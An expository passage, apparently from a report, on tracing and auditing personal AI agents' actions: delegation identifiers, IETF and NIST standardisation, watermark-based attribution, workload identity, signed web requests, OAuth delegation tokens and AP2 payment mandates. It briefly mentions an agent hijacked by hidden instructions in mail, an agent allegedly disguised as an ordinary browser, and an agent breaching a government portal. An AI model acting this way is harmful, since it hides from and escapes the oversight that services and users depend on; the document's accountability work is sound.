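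If the clinic keeps records but strips the identifier, the search doesn't find `act-7` even though it exists. The auditor has to ask the clinic to look for a booking in Ana's name at about the right time. Ana can probably find the booking this way, since the clinic knows her name, but the clinic's record no longer shows which agent asked for it or on what authority. The search also misses any further service that the clinic's agent called, because that service never received the identifier.

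Nian and colleagues measure this kind of loss with attribution completeness, the share of actions for which the full chain of responsibility can be recovered. Without the identifier, it falls from 3 out of 3 to 2 out of 3 for actions 6 to 8. Over all ten actions, it would still be 9 out of 10 if the other nine chains were intact, so an operator could report a good score without having the full chain for the only action that another company carried out.

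Clinics may have a good reason to remove identifiers, because a shared identifier lets services link a person's activities. The draft therefore allows a company to replace the delegation chain with an opaque code before a request leaves the company, and to keep the key in its own audit store. An auditor can still join the records if the company hands over the key.

Many existing connections have no obvious place for the delegation chain. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the proposal on an IETF mailing list, asked how delegation chains should work when a step uses cookies, API keys or home-made session tokens instead of OAuth. For example, when an agent books through the clinic's website in Ana's logged-in browser, the browser sends a cookie that identifies Ana, and the clinic has no token to check for a chain.

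### The state of standardisation

An audit context is useful only if companies that don't know each other use the same one, so it needs a standard. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (May 2026) asked the IETF for a "birds of a feather" session, a meeting to discuss whether to form a working group. The group would define the architecture, record formats and extensions to existing protocols, and would leave auditing policy to others.

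Birkholz (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, passed on an early comment from Thomas Fossati of the engineering organisation Linaro, who saw "quite a lot of overlap" between the proposal and the work of at least four existing groups. These are OAUTH (access tokens), WIMSE (the credentials of programs), SCITT (transparency logs) and RATS (attestation). Fossati called the overlap both good and bad and suggested showing those groups the proposal. Kühlewind's request lists the same four groups and two others.

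Some of the overlap is deliberate, because the architecture is meant to combine what these groups have built. The only entirely new item in the request is a data model for the records. That seems to be the strongest argument for a separate group, since the clinic and the payment company could both use OAuth correctly and still keep logs that nobody can join. Putting the context into tokens is a weaker argument, because the OAuth group could do that itself.

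The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July 2026, and the request's public history gives no reason. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the subject came back in November, at an AUDIT session at IETF 127 in San Francisco. Before there can be a standard, the IETF still has to approve a charter for a working group, and the group then has to agree on the formats.

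The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also at an early stage. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) covers a talk by NIST's Ryan Galluzzo. NIST had received about 650 responses to a paper on agent identity, and most respondents who expressed a view on standards preferred to extend existing ones. Which evidence to require for a delegated action, and when to require it, was still unsettled.

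### When only the text is left

An auditor who has no shared identifier, or no logs at all, sometimes has to work from a piece of text alone, such as a confirmation that the assistant and the clinic's agent wrote together and Ana copied into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for this situation, implicit execution tracing, which uses a key to mark each agent's wording.

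A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it scores every token in its vocabulary, and software picks the next token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. Implicit execution tracing changes the scores slightly before the pick. The agent's secret key determines a fixed pattern of small increases and decreases. The software shuffles the vocabulary in an order that depends on the key and the last few tokens, applies the pattern to the scores and undoes the shuffle. The order keeps changing, so the agent doesn't favour the same words throughout.

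To read the marks, the auditor takes each token in the text and each agent $a$ in the registry of keys, repeats the shuffle and looks up the value $x_j(a)$ that the agent's pattern gave to the token at position $j$. One token proves very little, so the method averages over a window of $w$ tokens:

$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

The agent that wrote the passage should have the highest average, because its key made those tokens slightly more likely. Where the highest average changes from one agent to another, the method searches for a boundary between their contributions.

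In the tests where the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent, two older watermarking schemes, given a separate key for each agent, reached 74.4% to 84.2%. A method that used no marks, only the similarity of a passage to each agent's typical text, reached 72.9% to 76.6%. The marks therefore added 5 to 12 percentage points over style alone, which is useful but less impressive than the method's overall accuracy. In a separate check on arithmetic and school mathematics, the marks made no significant difference to the models' accuracy.

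Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from Who&When transcripts, restored them from the marks, and had a language model name the agent that had caused each failed run. The model was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, a figure that doesn't measure how much text the method attributed. The low score without marks is a slightly unfair comparison, because a transcript without names gives the model nobody to name. The results with intact transcripts are more informative. The model found the right agent in only 33% to 54% of those cases, depending on the search procedure, so much of the difficulty lies in assigning blame, even when it is clear who wrote what.

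The method works only if every agent marks its text before anything goes wrong. Ana's operator would also need control over how the model picks its tokens, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have. Heavy rewriting gradually removes the marks, and Nian and colleagues don't cover deliberate removal or forgery. A short note to a manager may also contain too few tokens for a reliable average.

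Even under good conditions, the marks show only which agents wrote the surviving text. They can't recover the reservation or the payment. The order of the passages doesn't reveal who contacted whom, since agents may have exchanged messages that never reached the final text. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) adds that a text watermark at best identifies the model that produced a text, not the account that ran it. Implicit execution tracing gives each agent a key, and the registry would have to link that key to an account.

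Text marks don't suit most of what a personal agent does. *TRACE* (2026) points out that an agent's choices end up as tool calls and structured records, and that most of the tokens that would have carried the mark are lost on the way. Some researchers therefore mark behaviour instead, using a secret key to bias the agent's choice between possible actions. Behaviour has much less room for a mark than text does. *TRACE* counted about 1.4 effective groups of decisions per task on ToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, and 23 to 25 steps per task on ALFWorld, a simulated household. Often only one tool will do the job, and pushing the agent towards another would spoil the task. *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) lists as an open question whether such marks remain readable when the agent's circumstances change during a run. Ana's assistant could perhaps have carried a mark in the order in which it queried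 the two clinics, but not in the payment, because it had only one way to pay.

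## Telling agents apart from people and from one another

Joined records are of little use if they all name the same person. Suppose Ana gave the assistant her mail password when she set it up. The mail provider's log entry for action 10 shows her account, the time and her manager's address, just as it would if she had typed the email herself. The calendar's log likewise shows only that Ana looked at her appointments.

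From the log entry alone, an auditor can't tell whether Ana wrote the email, the assistant wrote it at her request, or the assistant followed an instruction that someone had hidden in a message. A thief with her password would leave the same entry. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* describes the same problem in government offices, where a log may show that an employee's account opened a system but not whether the employee or an agent was using it.

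Ana could also exploit the gap by sending her manager a rude email and blaming the assistant, and nothing in the log would disprove her claim. The log lacks what security engineers call non-repudiation, which is evidence strong enough that people can't credibly deny what they did. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, warns that shared credentials create this kind of gap, and that it matters most for financial transactions and health information, both of which are involved in Ana's run.

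The post reports that people now commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. An agent can also ask for a password during a task, for instance through elicitation, an MCP feature for requesting more information from the user. MCP includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, but the warning doesn't prevent an agent from doing so.

Vinay Thakker, a technology executive interviewed in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), suggests instead that an agent doing a job for a business, such as sorting every customer's support tickets, should run under its own identity. An agent doing a task for one person should also have its own identity, but each request should carry that person's identity too, so that the logs show both names. Ana's assistant is the second kind. If the operator registers its app with her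 mail provider and uses an access token, the provider can record "assistant app, for Ana" instead of "Ana".

### What an identifier can name

The words "assistant app" in that entry could mean several things. Flanagan reports that engineers at the IETF's November meeting discussed how loosely people have used OAuth's client identifiers, which may identify a piece of software or one running copy of it. Sharif distinguishes the implementation, the running instance and the principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for), and uses "agent identity" only for a credential that belongs to one instance. An auditor also needs to know the operator, which may be a different company from the software's developer.

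| The identifier names | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Assistant, version 4.2 | Does this product have a known fault? |
| The running instance | The run that Ana started at 13:58 | What else did this particular agent do? |
| The operator | The company that runs the assistant | Who holds the rest of the record and can answer for the agent? |
| The user | Ana | Whose permission did the agent need? |

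Suppose the clinic finds that assistants keep booking the wrong day. The software's name and version would show whether all the mistakes come from version 4.2. But version 4.2 may be running for ten thousand other people at the same moment, so to investigate Ana's booking, the clinic also needs to know which instance made it and which operator to ask for the log.

Instances are the hardest of the four to define. The assistant might start a second agent to compare prices, and the clinic would then receive a request from an instance Ana didn't start herself. One process on the operator's server might also handle hundreds of users at once. An identifier for the process would cover all of them, so the operator has to create a separate identifier for each user's run.

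### Workload identity

Companies had to tell their own programs apart long before they had agents. They call a running program a workload, and many of them identify workloads with the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE). It gives each program a short-lived credential without storing a password in the program's files. For Ana's assistant, it would work roughly like this:

1. The operator registers the assistant under an identifier, such as `operator.example/assistant/booking`, and lists the properties that the genuine program should have. These might include the hash of its code and the system account it runs under.
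2. When the assistant starts, it asks an identity service on the same machine for a credential. It doesn't send a secret with the request.
3. The identity service asks the operating system which process made the request, and compares that process with the registered properties.
4. If they match, the assistant receives a private key and a signed document that ties the matching public key to its identifier. The document often lasts only about an hour, and the assistant fetches a new one before it expires.
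5. When the assistant contacts another program, it shows the document and uses the private key to prove that the document belongs to it.

Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* recommends that an agent's registration name its purpose, owner, permitted tools and level of risk, and that a human approve the registration. An auditor could then compare what the agent did with what it was registered to do.

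The proof in the last step is what separates this from an ordinary access token. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, as a cinema ticket does. If a thief copies one from a log file, the service can't distinguish the thief from the assistant. With a key-bound credential, the other program sends a fresh random number $r$, and the assistant returns a signature on it:

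$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(r)$$

The other program checks $\sigma$ with the public key in the document. A thief who copied the document but not the private key $sk$ can't produce the signature. NIST recommends a similar safeguard, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, for access tokens.

This exchange normally protects one connection, but a request may pass through gateways that end the connection and open another. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) is developing a way to send the proof with the request itself. The assistant attaches an identity token that contains its public key and a second token that it signs with its private key and addresses to the intended recipient. The recipient checks both. If someone copies the pair, another recipient will reject it, and it soon expires.

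These checks show a service that the program holds a key and that the operator's identity service vouched for the program. This is good evidence inside one company, but the clinic must first obtain the identity service's public key and decide to trust it. The operator runs the identity service, so it could register a modified assistant under the usual name without the clinic noticing.

A valid credential also doesn't show why the agent acted. If a hidden instruction in Ana's mail takes over the assistant, the program, key and identifier all stay the same. The operator's setup can also make agents look identical in the logs. Thakker warns that this happens when several agents send their requests through a proxy that attaches one shared credential.

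*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity bound to claims such as a signature of its current code and model. Services would check these claims at every critical operation, which could reveal that someone had replaced the model halfway through a run. But an operator that rents its model over the internet can't inspect the model's files, so it would have to rely on the provider for the claim about the model.

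### Signed web requests

Most websites that an agent visits have no prior arrangement with its operator. They usually recognise visitors by the user-agent header, a line in each request that names the browser or program. Any program can put any name there, including an ordinary browser's. Some sites also check the network address, but an agent running on the user's own computer has the user's address.

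Web Bot Auth, which an IETF group is developing, replaces the unsupported name with a signature. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from 2024 for signing chosen parts of a web request. The operator first creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard location on its own website. For each request, the software then assembles a short text, which might look like this in simplified form:

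```
"@authority": clinic.example
"signature-agent": operator.example
"@signature-params": created=14:01:10; expires=14:02:10; keyid="k7"; tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The first line is the site that should receive the request, and the second shows where to find the operator's directory. The third contains the time limits, the key's identifier and a tag that marks the signature's purpose. The software signs this text with the private key and sends the signature and its parameters in headers.

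The clinic rebuilds the same text from the request it received. It fetches key `k7` from the operator's directory, or uses a stored copy, then checks the signature and the time. If both are valid, the sender holds the private key that matches a public key published by `operator.example`. A program that only copied the operator's name into its headers would fail the signature check.

The signature in the example doesn't cover the body of the request, where the day and time of the appointment would be. The clinic could therefore keep it as evidence that the operator's software contacted it at about 14:01, but not that the software asked for Thursday. HTTP Message Signatures lets the sender also sign the page's path and a hash of the body, and an operator that expects disputes about bookings should sign both. The signer can also add a number that it uses only once, which lets the clinic reject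 a copied request even if it arrives within the time limit.

The clinic can't tell from a valid signature whether the operator is honest. Anyone can register a domain, publish a key and sign requests, so sites have to decide which operators to admit. The signature also doesn't identify Ana or show that she asked for an appointment. If the operator uses one key for all its customers, the clinic can't distinguish her run from another customer's.

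The clinic learns even less from an unsigned request, which may come from a person or from an agent whose operator never adopted the standard. Signing is also harder for agents that run in the user's own browser. If the private key is stored on Ana's computer, other software there might steal it and sign requests in the operator's name. If the key stays on the operator's server, the browser has to get a signature from the server for each request.

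### NIST's programme

NIST first took up these problems for agents inside companies. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), it asked for comments on how to apply existing identity standards to agents. It asked some very basic questions, such as which details an agent's identity must include, whether those details should change with each task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisations. It also asked how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorisation so that neither side could deny them later.

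The paper considered standards including SPIFFE, OAuth and MCP. It left outside agents from untrusted sources to possible later work, and Ana's assistant is such an agent from the clinic's point of view. Starting with companies' own agents was reasonable, since a company controls both those agents and the systems they use, but it postponed the case that matters most for personal agents.

The August post acknowledges that companies have little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent and may struggle to tell it from a human, especially when the user has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is looking at agent authenticators that it could bind to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as early. NIST adds that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. Biometric Update reports that NIST has since decided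 to include consumer uses in the project.

On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. They also call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, human involvement when stakes are higher, and a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. An agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try.

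NIST acknowledges that standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. SPIFFE comes fairly close to giving an agent a separate identity inside one company. Tracing a consumer's agent to the person who launched it is much harder when that person's browser session is the only credential the service receives. NIST plans to demonstrate the tenets in company and consumer settings, then publish a practice guide with example implementations.

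### How deployed agents present themselves

Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most of the 30 agents in their index did not disclose to users or third parties by default that they were AI. "Ecosystem interaction", the index's category for identification methods, interoperability standards and conduct on the web, was one of the two categories in which information was most often missing.

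Staufer and colleagues didn't test how the agents behaved, so an agent might identify itself in a way its developer never documented. They invited all the developers to correct their entries, but only four of 30 provided substantive comments. An undocumented signal would hardly help the clinic, which wouldn't know what to look for.

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity (*Amazon v. Perplexity*) over an agent that browsed the retailer's site as an ordinary customer. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's logged-in account. The appeals court said that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

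Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that its AI shopping assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms of service, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon also claims that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of shopping, and that Perplexity later resumed it with its agent disguised as a normal Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

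Amazon argued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, that a customer's permission isn't enough if the site itself has refused. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a supporting precedent, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 ruling that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users have voluntarily shared their credentials. On 9 March 2026 a district court found that Amazon was likely to win and issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

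Perplexity said the dispute was about users' right to choose their own AI. It also accused Amazon of trying to keep agents out because they don't look at advertising, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports. EFF, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in court and argued that users, rather than the company, operate the tool.

The Ninth Circuit agreed on 4 August 2026 and lifted the injunction. It held that Perplexity probably does not "access" Amazon's computers within the meaning of the Act, because its users do. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first ruling by a federal appeals court on how the Act applies to AI agents. The court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To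 Block Perplexity* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's AI shopping agent assesses Amazon's chances under computer-access laws at an early stage of the case. The appeals court returned the case to the district court, where it continues, as McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Rijo (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding, in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The ruling also doesn't settle whether an agent has to identify itself, because it concerns who accessed the site.

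If the user is the one who accesses the site, a log that lists only the customer identifies the right party under this law. But it is a poor audit record, because a customer who received the wrong product couldn't use it to show whether she or the assistant had chosen it. The dispute also exposes a weakness of voluntary identification, since a site that can recognise agents can block them. Perplexity would have had little reason to sign its requests while Amazon was trying to keep it out.

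Services that can't recognise an agent may have to wait for its operator to come forward. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached the country's Medicare portal, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of a security company. The delay may include time after OpenAI discovered the breach, so it doesn't measure how long it took to identify the agent. It still matters for log retention, because a portal that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had none left to check the operator's account of the breach against.

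### What identifiers reveal about the user

Identifying every agent would also make its user easier to track. Suppose Ana's assistant shows the same instance identifier to both clinics and, a week later, to a job site and a letting agency. Any two of them could compare their logs and link the visits, even if neither knew her name. Once one of them learned her name and shared it, the others could attach it to their own records of her visits.

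Flanagan worries that requests from agents may reveal why people visit websites as well as which ones they visit. She compares knowing that someone looked at several airline websites with knowing that they told an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company involved needs all of this information, but a shared identifier could let someone assemble it. Even the name of the software can be revealing if, for example, the agent is designed for people with a particular disability.

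The objection is strongest against identifiers for instances and users. If an operator signs all its customers' requests with one key, a site learns which company runs the agent but can't tell Ana from the other customers, provided there are enough of them. An auditor can't find her run from that signature either. Several techniques are meant to give the auditor more detail without giving it to every service.

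One is the pairwise identifier, which is different for each service. OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, already supports it. The operator could compute it by hashing a secret $k$ together with the user $u$ and the service $s$:

$$p_s = H(k \,\|\, u \,\|\, s)$$

The first clinic always sees the same value for Ana, so it can recognise her assistant when it returns. The second clinic sees a different value, and the clinics can't tell that both values belong to her without $k$. The operator can recompute both values for an auditor. The assistant also needs a different key pair for each clinic, because the clinics could link its visits if it showed them the same public key. They can still link the visits if Ana gives both clinics the same phone number.

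Selective disclosure limits what a service learns from a credential. Instead of signing Ana's details directly, the issuer hashes each one together with a random value and signs the list of hashes:

$$d_i = H(r_i \,\|\, n_i \,\|\, v_i)$$

where $n_i$ is the name of a detail, $v_i$ is its content and $r_i$ is the random value, which stops a service from guessing the content and testing the guess. A credential might contain Ana's name, her date of birth and the fact that she is a customer of the operator. To show the first clinic only that it acts for a genuine customer, the assistant reveals that detail and its random value. The clinic computes the hash and looks for it in the signed list. It learns nothing about her name, but the list itself is unique to her credential, so two clinics that saw the same list could link her visits. The issuer can prevent this with a fresh credential for each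 visit.

A service may not need any lasting identifier. Flanagan points out that an agent can establish its authority to do something without revealing who gave it that authority. Blind signatures can do a simple version of this. The assistant generates a random number and disguises it mathematically. An issuer that knows Ana, perhaps her health insurer, checks that she is entitled to ask for an appointment and signs the disguised number. The assistant then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The clinic can check the signature and refuse any number it has seen before, but even if it compares records with the insurer, they can't use the number to identify Ana. Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, uses this idea to let visitors show websites that they have passed a check elsewhere.

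An auditor can't trace such a number back to Ana either. If the assistant made a hundred bookings and cancelled them all, the clinic would know that somebody entitled to an appointment was responsible, but nobody could find out who. A compromise is to attach the user's identity in encrypted form and give the key to a third party, which decrypts it only after a justified complaint. Ana and the clinic then both depend on that party, which could decrypt her identity without good reason or refuse to do so when the clinic's complaint is justified.

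The right amount of identification therefore varies within a single run. The clinic that only quotes a price at action 4 needs only a sign that a known operator is responsible for the request. The clinic that takes the booking needs Ana's name, because she has to turn up on Thursday, but it doesn't need an identifier that the job site will also see.

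## Proving that the user authorised the action

A log that names both Ana and her assistant doesn't show what she allowed it to do. She made her request in the assistant's app, so her mail provider, the clinic and the payment company can check only the credential the assistant shows them. An auditor therefore has to find out how much of Ana's request that credential contains, and who vouches for it.

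### From the consent screen to the token

OAuth dates from a time when the program asking for access was usually another website. As South, Marro and colleagues (2025) explain in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a typical case is an online calendar that reads a user's itinerary from an airline. The user approves the connection once, and the calendar can keep reading the itinerary while she is offline. An assistant gets into a mailbox in much the same way:

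1. The assistant's app sends Ana's browser to the mail provider's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens. The request contains the app's identifier and the scopes it wants, such as reading and sending mail.
2. Ana logs in at the provider, and a consent screen shows her the app's name and the scopes.
3. She approves, and the provider sends her browser back to the app with a one-time code.
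4. The app exchanges the code for an access token. It often receives a refresh token too, which lets it get new access tokens without asking her again.
5. The app attaches the access token to every request, and the mail service checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

The best evidence of consent here is the provider's record of step 3, which can show who approved which app, for which scopes, and when. The token is weaker evidence because the provider signs it, not Ana. The approval may also be old. If Ana connected the assistant in March and it emails her manager in November, she gave her approval eight months before the email, when nobody had thought of sending it.

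### Naming the agent beside the user

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes a standard way to trade one token for another. The program requesting the new token sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents the user. It can add an actor token, which represents whoever will act. The server checks what it received and issues a token for a particular service.

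If the new token identifies only Ana, the assistant is impersonating her, and the service can't distinguish the two. If the server issues a delegation token instead, Ana remains the subject and an extra field, the `act` claim, identifies the assistant. The token for Ana's email might contain the following, with the times written out for readability:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.mail.example",
  "aud": "https://api.mail.example",
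  "sub": "ana@mail.example",
  "client_id": "assistant-app",
  "scope": "mail.read mail.send",
  "nbf": "14:00",
  "exp": "14:30",
  "act": { "sub": "https://operator.example/assistant/run-1358" }
}
```

The first two lines name the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it, while `nbf` and `exp` set when the token becomes valid and when it expires. Three fields identify parties, and McGuinness's draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) explains how they differ. The `client_id` identifies the app as its developer registered it, `sub` identifies the person who gave the authority, and the `sub` inside `act` identifies the party using that authority.

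With this token, the mail provider can log "run 1358 of the assistant, for Ana". But the authorisation server doesn't have to include an `act` claim, so an operator may use token exchange and still end up impersonating its users. For stricter control, the server can put a `may_act` claim in Ana's original token to identify who may act for her, and refuse anyone else who presents the token for exchange.

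### One payment, this clinic, at most 60 euros

The scope `mail.send` covers any email to anyone, and a similar scope for payments would cover any payment. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a parameter called `authorization_details` for narrower requests, such as a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant. A permission for Ana's payment could look like this:

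```
{
  "type": "https://pay.example/single-payment",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "creditorName": "Second Clinic",
  "maximumAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "60.00" },
  "maximumUses": 1
}
```

The authorisation server shows Ana these details on the consent screen and enforces them together with the payment service. It also returns the granted details with the token, although it may omit some values. The operator can therefore log both the request and the permission granted.

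The last two fields are invented for this example. The standard defines a few common fields and leaves the rest to each service, and a server must refuse any request that contains a type or field it doesn't know. The assistant can therefore ask for a limit of 60 euros only if the payment company has defined a field for it. An agent that comes across a new service halfway through a task may have no way to learn which fields that service accepts. Developers now have to settle this by separate agreement, so Zehavi (2026) proposes in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that servers publish descriptions of their types.

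A permission covers every combination of the actions and kinds of data it lists. If it lists "read" and "write" as actions, and "calendar" and "mail" as kinds of data, it covers all four combinations. An operator that only wants the assistant to read the calendar and write mail has to list two separate permissions in its request. Otherwise, the assistant will also be able to change Ana's appointments.

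A detailed permission for the email could name the manager as the only recipient, but a field limiting the content to "no more than she needs to know" would be much harder to write.

### Passing authority on

At action 6 the assistant gives part of its authority to the clinic's agent. Let $S_0$ be the set of actions that Ana permits the assistant, and $S_i$ the set that remains after $i$ hand-offs. Each hand-off may keep the authority the same or narrow it, but never widen it:

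$$S_{i+1} \subseteq S_i$$

An assistant with permission to book one Thursday appointment can let the clinic's agent reserve 15:00 on Thursday, but not a Friday slot or a course of ten sessions. If no agent in the chain can pass on more permission than it has, the last one can't do anything that Ana didn't permit.

For plain scopes, a server can check the rule by comparing two lists of words. Detailed permissions are harder to compare. "Write" includes "read" at some services but not at others, so Lodderstedt and colleagues give no general method for deciding which of two requests asks for more. Comparing the text can even give the wrong answer, because deleting the line with the 60 euro limit from Ana's permission would shorten the text but broaden the permission.

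### Why the clinic can't check the chain

Token exchange can record a chain by placing one `act` claim inside another. When the clinic's agent calls the clinic's calendar, its token might contain:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "https://clinic.example/booking-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "https://operator.example/assistant/run-1358" }
}
```

The outer entry is the current actor and the inner one is the assistant that called it. Jones and colleagues treat earlier actors as information only, and a service must not use them when it decides whether to grant access, although the entries look like the delegation chain an auditor needs. The token also contains only the final scope, $S_1$, so the calendar can't compare it with $S_0$ and must rely on the server that issued the token to have done so.

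That trust is reasonable inside one company, which runs both the server and the service. But the clinic would have to trust a server run by an operator it may never have heard of. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, splits this into two problems. The clinic first needs the operator's public key, which a public directory could supply. It then has to know that the key belongs to the real company of that name, and Reece argues that the clinic must at first take this on trust, whatever directory it uses. It would only have to do so once per operator, because the operator can use its old key to vouch for later ones.

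Alternatively, the clinic could ask the operator's server about each request as it arrives. This would add a delay and fail whenever that server is down. It would also tell the operator about every use of Ana's authority, including uses further along the chain that the operator would not otherwise see.

*AI Identity* (2026) reviewed the available standards and found none ready for production that traces several hand-offs back to a human in a way every service along the chain can verify. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) state more narrowly that token exchange permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain of actors. Their draft offers six variants, including one that discloses the full chain and one that discloses only a subset.

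### Proposals for authority that crosses companies

South and colleagues propose a scheme that relies on the user's signature. Ana logs in to an OpenID provider, a company that confirms identities to other websites, and registers her assistant there. Three tokens are then sent together. One describes Ana, one describes the assistant, and the third, the delegation token, states what the assistant may do for her. Ana signs the delegation token, which contains references to the other two, such as their hashes, so nobody can attach her permission to a different agent. The delegation token also has an expiry time or an address for checking whether she has withdrawn it, and it can include the purpose of the task and an address for audit records.

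This is better evidence than an ordinary access token, because the provider alone could not produce it. But its value depends on who holds Ana's signing key. If the key is stored in the assistant's app, the operator could sign for her.

South and colleagues also want users to state limits in ordinary language. A model would translate "read my calendar but not my work files" into formal rules, and the user would review them before they took effect. Ana could then hold the operator to rules that a machine can check. South and colleagues leave open how reliable the translation is, and a user who can't read the formal rules can't correct them.

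Other proposals extend OAuth itself, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) refers to several of the drafts. An identity assertion grant works between companies that rely on the same login provider. The provider signs a statement about the user, and the second company's server exchanges it for a token of its own. This suits an employer whose staff use a dozen connected products, but Ana's clinic and her assistant's operator don't share a login provider. Transaction tokens carry the user's identity and the details of the original request through a series of programs, usually within one company. Once Ana's booking request reached the clinic, they could keep her limit of 60 euros attached to it as it moved through the clinic's systems. McGuinness points out that these formats don't yet represent the actor consistently, so an auditor may find the same assistant recorded in different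 ways.

Reece sets requirements and deliberately leaves the mechanism open. A service should be able to verify from the credential alone that no hop had more authority than the one before, and that nobody along the way replaced Ana with another user. Reece also acknowledges that these checks assume the agent has no other way in, a gap that matters a great deal for personal agents. If the assistant holds a token limited to one payment but also works in Ana's logged-in browser, it can pay through the browser, and even a valid token would provide no evidence about that payment. *AI Identity* describes one remedy, a vault that keeps the real credentials and gives the agent only references to them.

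### Signed intent in payments

User authorisation has become most concrete in payments. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what the user agreed to. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers what it may pay. Each can be open, with limits but no particular purchase, or closed, for one exact purchase.

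If the clinic and the payment company supported AP2, Ana could authorise the booking before leaving her desk:

1. The assistant drafts two open mandates with her limits, and adds its own public key.
2. A trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls, shows Ana the limits, and she signs.
3. The clinic sends the assistant a signed checkout $J$ for Thursday at 15:00, price 55 euros.
4. The assistant makes two closed mandates that contain the hash $h = H(J)$, and signs them with its own key.
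5. The clinic checks $h$ and the limits in the checkout mandate. The company that holds Ana's card details checks the payment mandate before it releases them.
6. The clinic and its payment processor return signed receipts, each of which refers to the hash of the mandate it answers.

The checks in step 5 must run in ordinary code, even if the company uses a language model to deal with customers. If Ana is present, she can skip the open mandates and sign the exact purchase herself.

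In the joined records, an auditor had to guess from the payee and the amount that a payment belonged to a reservation. The shared hash $h$ removes the need to guess, because both mandates contain it and only one checkout produces it. In a dispute, the auditor recomputes $h$, verifies the signatures and limits, and matches the receipts to the mandates.

| Ana's complaint | What the mandates could show |
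|---|---|
| She never agreed to a payment | Whether a valid open mandate exists, and what limits it set |
| The clinic charged 75 euros | The price the clinic signed, and her limit of 60 |
| The appointment was on Friday | Which day the clinic put in the checkout it signed |
| She wanted a therapist who treats knees | Nothing, unless a mandate included that condition |

Some of these answers are weaker than they look. AP2 allows verifiers to accept signatures from a list of trusted agent providers in place of the user's own. The answer to the first complaint would then depend on the provider's word that Ana had agreed. The answer to the Friday complaint depends on which limits are available. Eco, a payments company, lists these limits for open payment mandates: a budget, an amount range, permitted payees and a range of payment dates. A payment date doesn't fix the day of an appointment, so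 someone would have to define a new limit for that, which AP2 permits.

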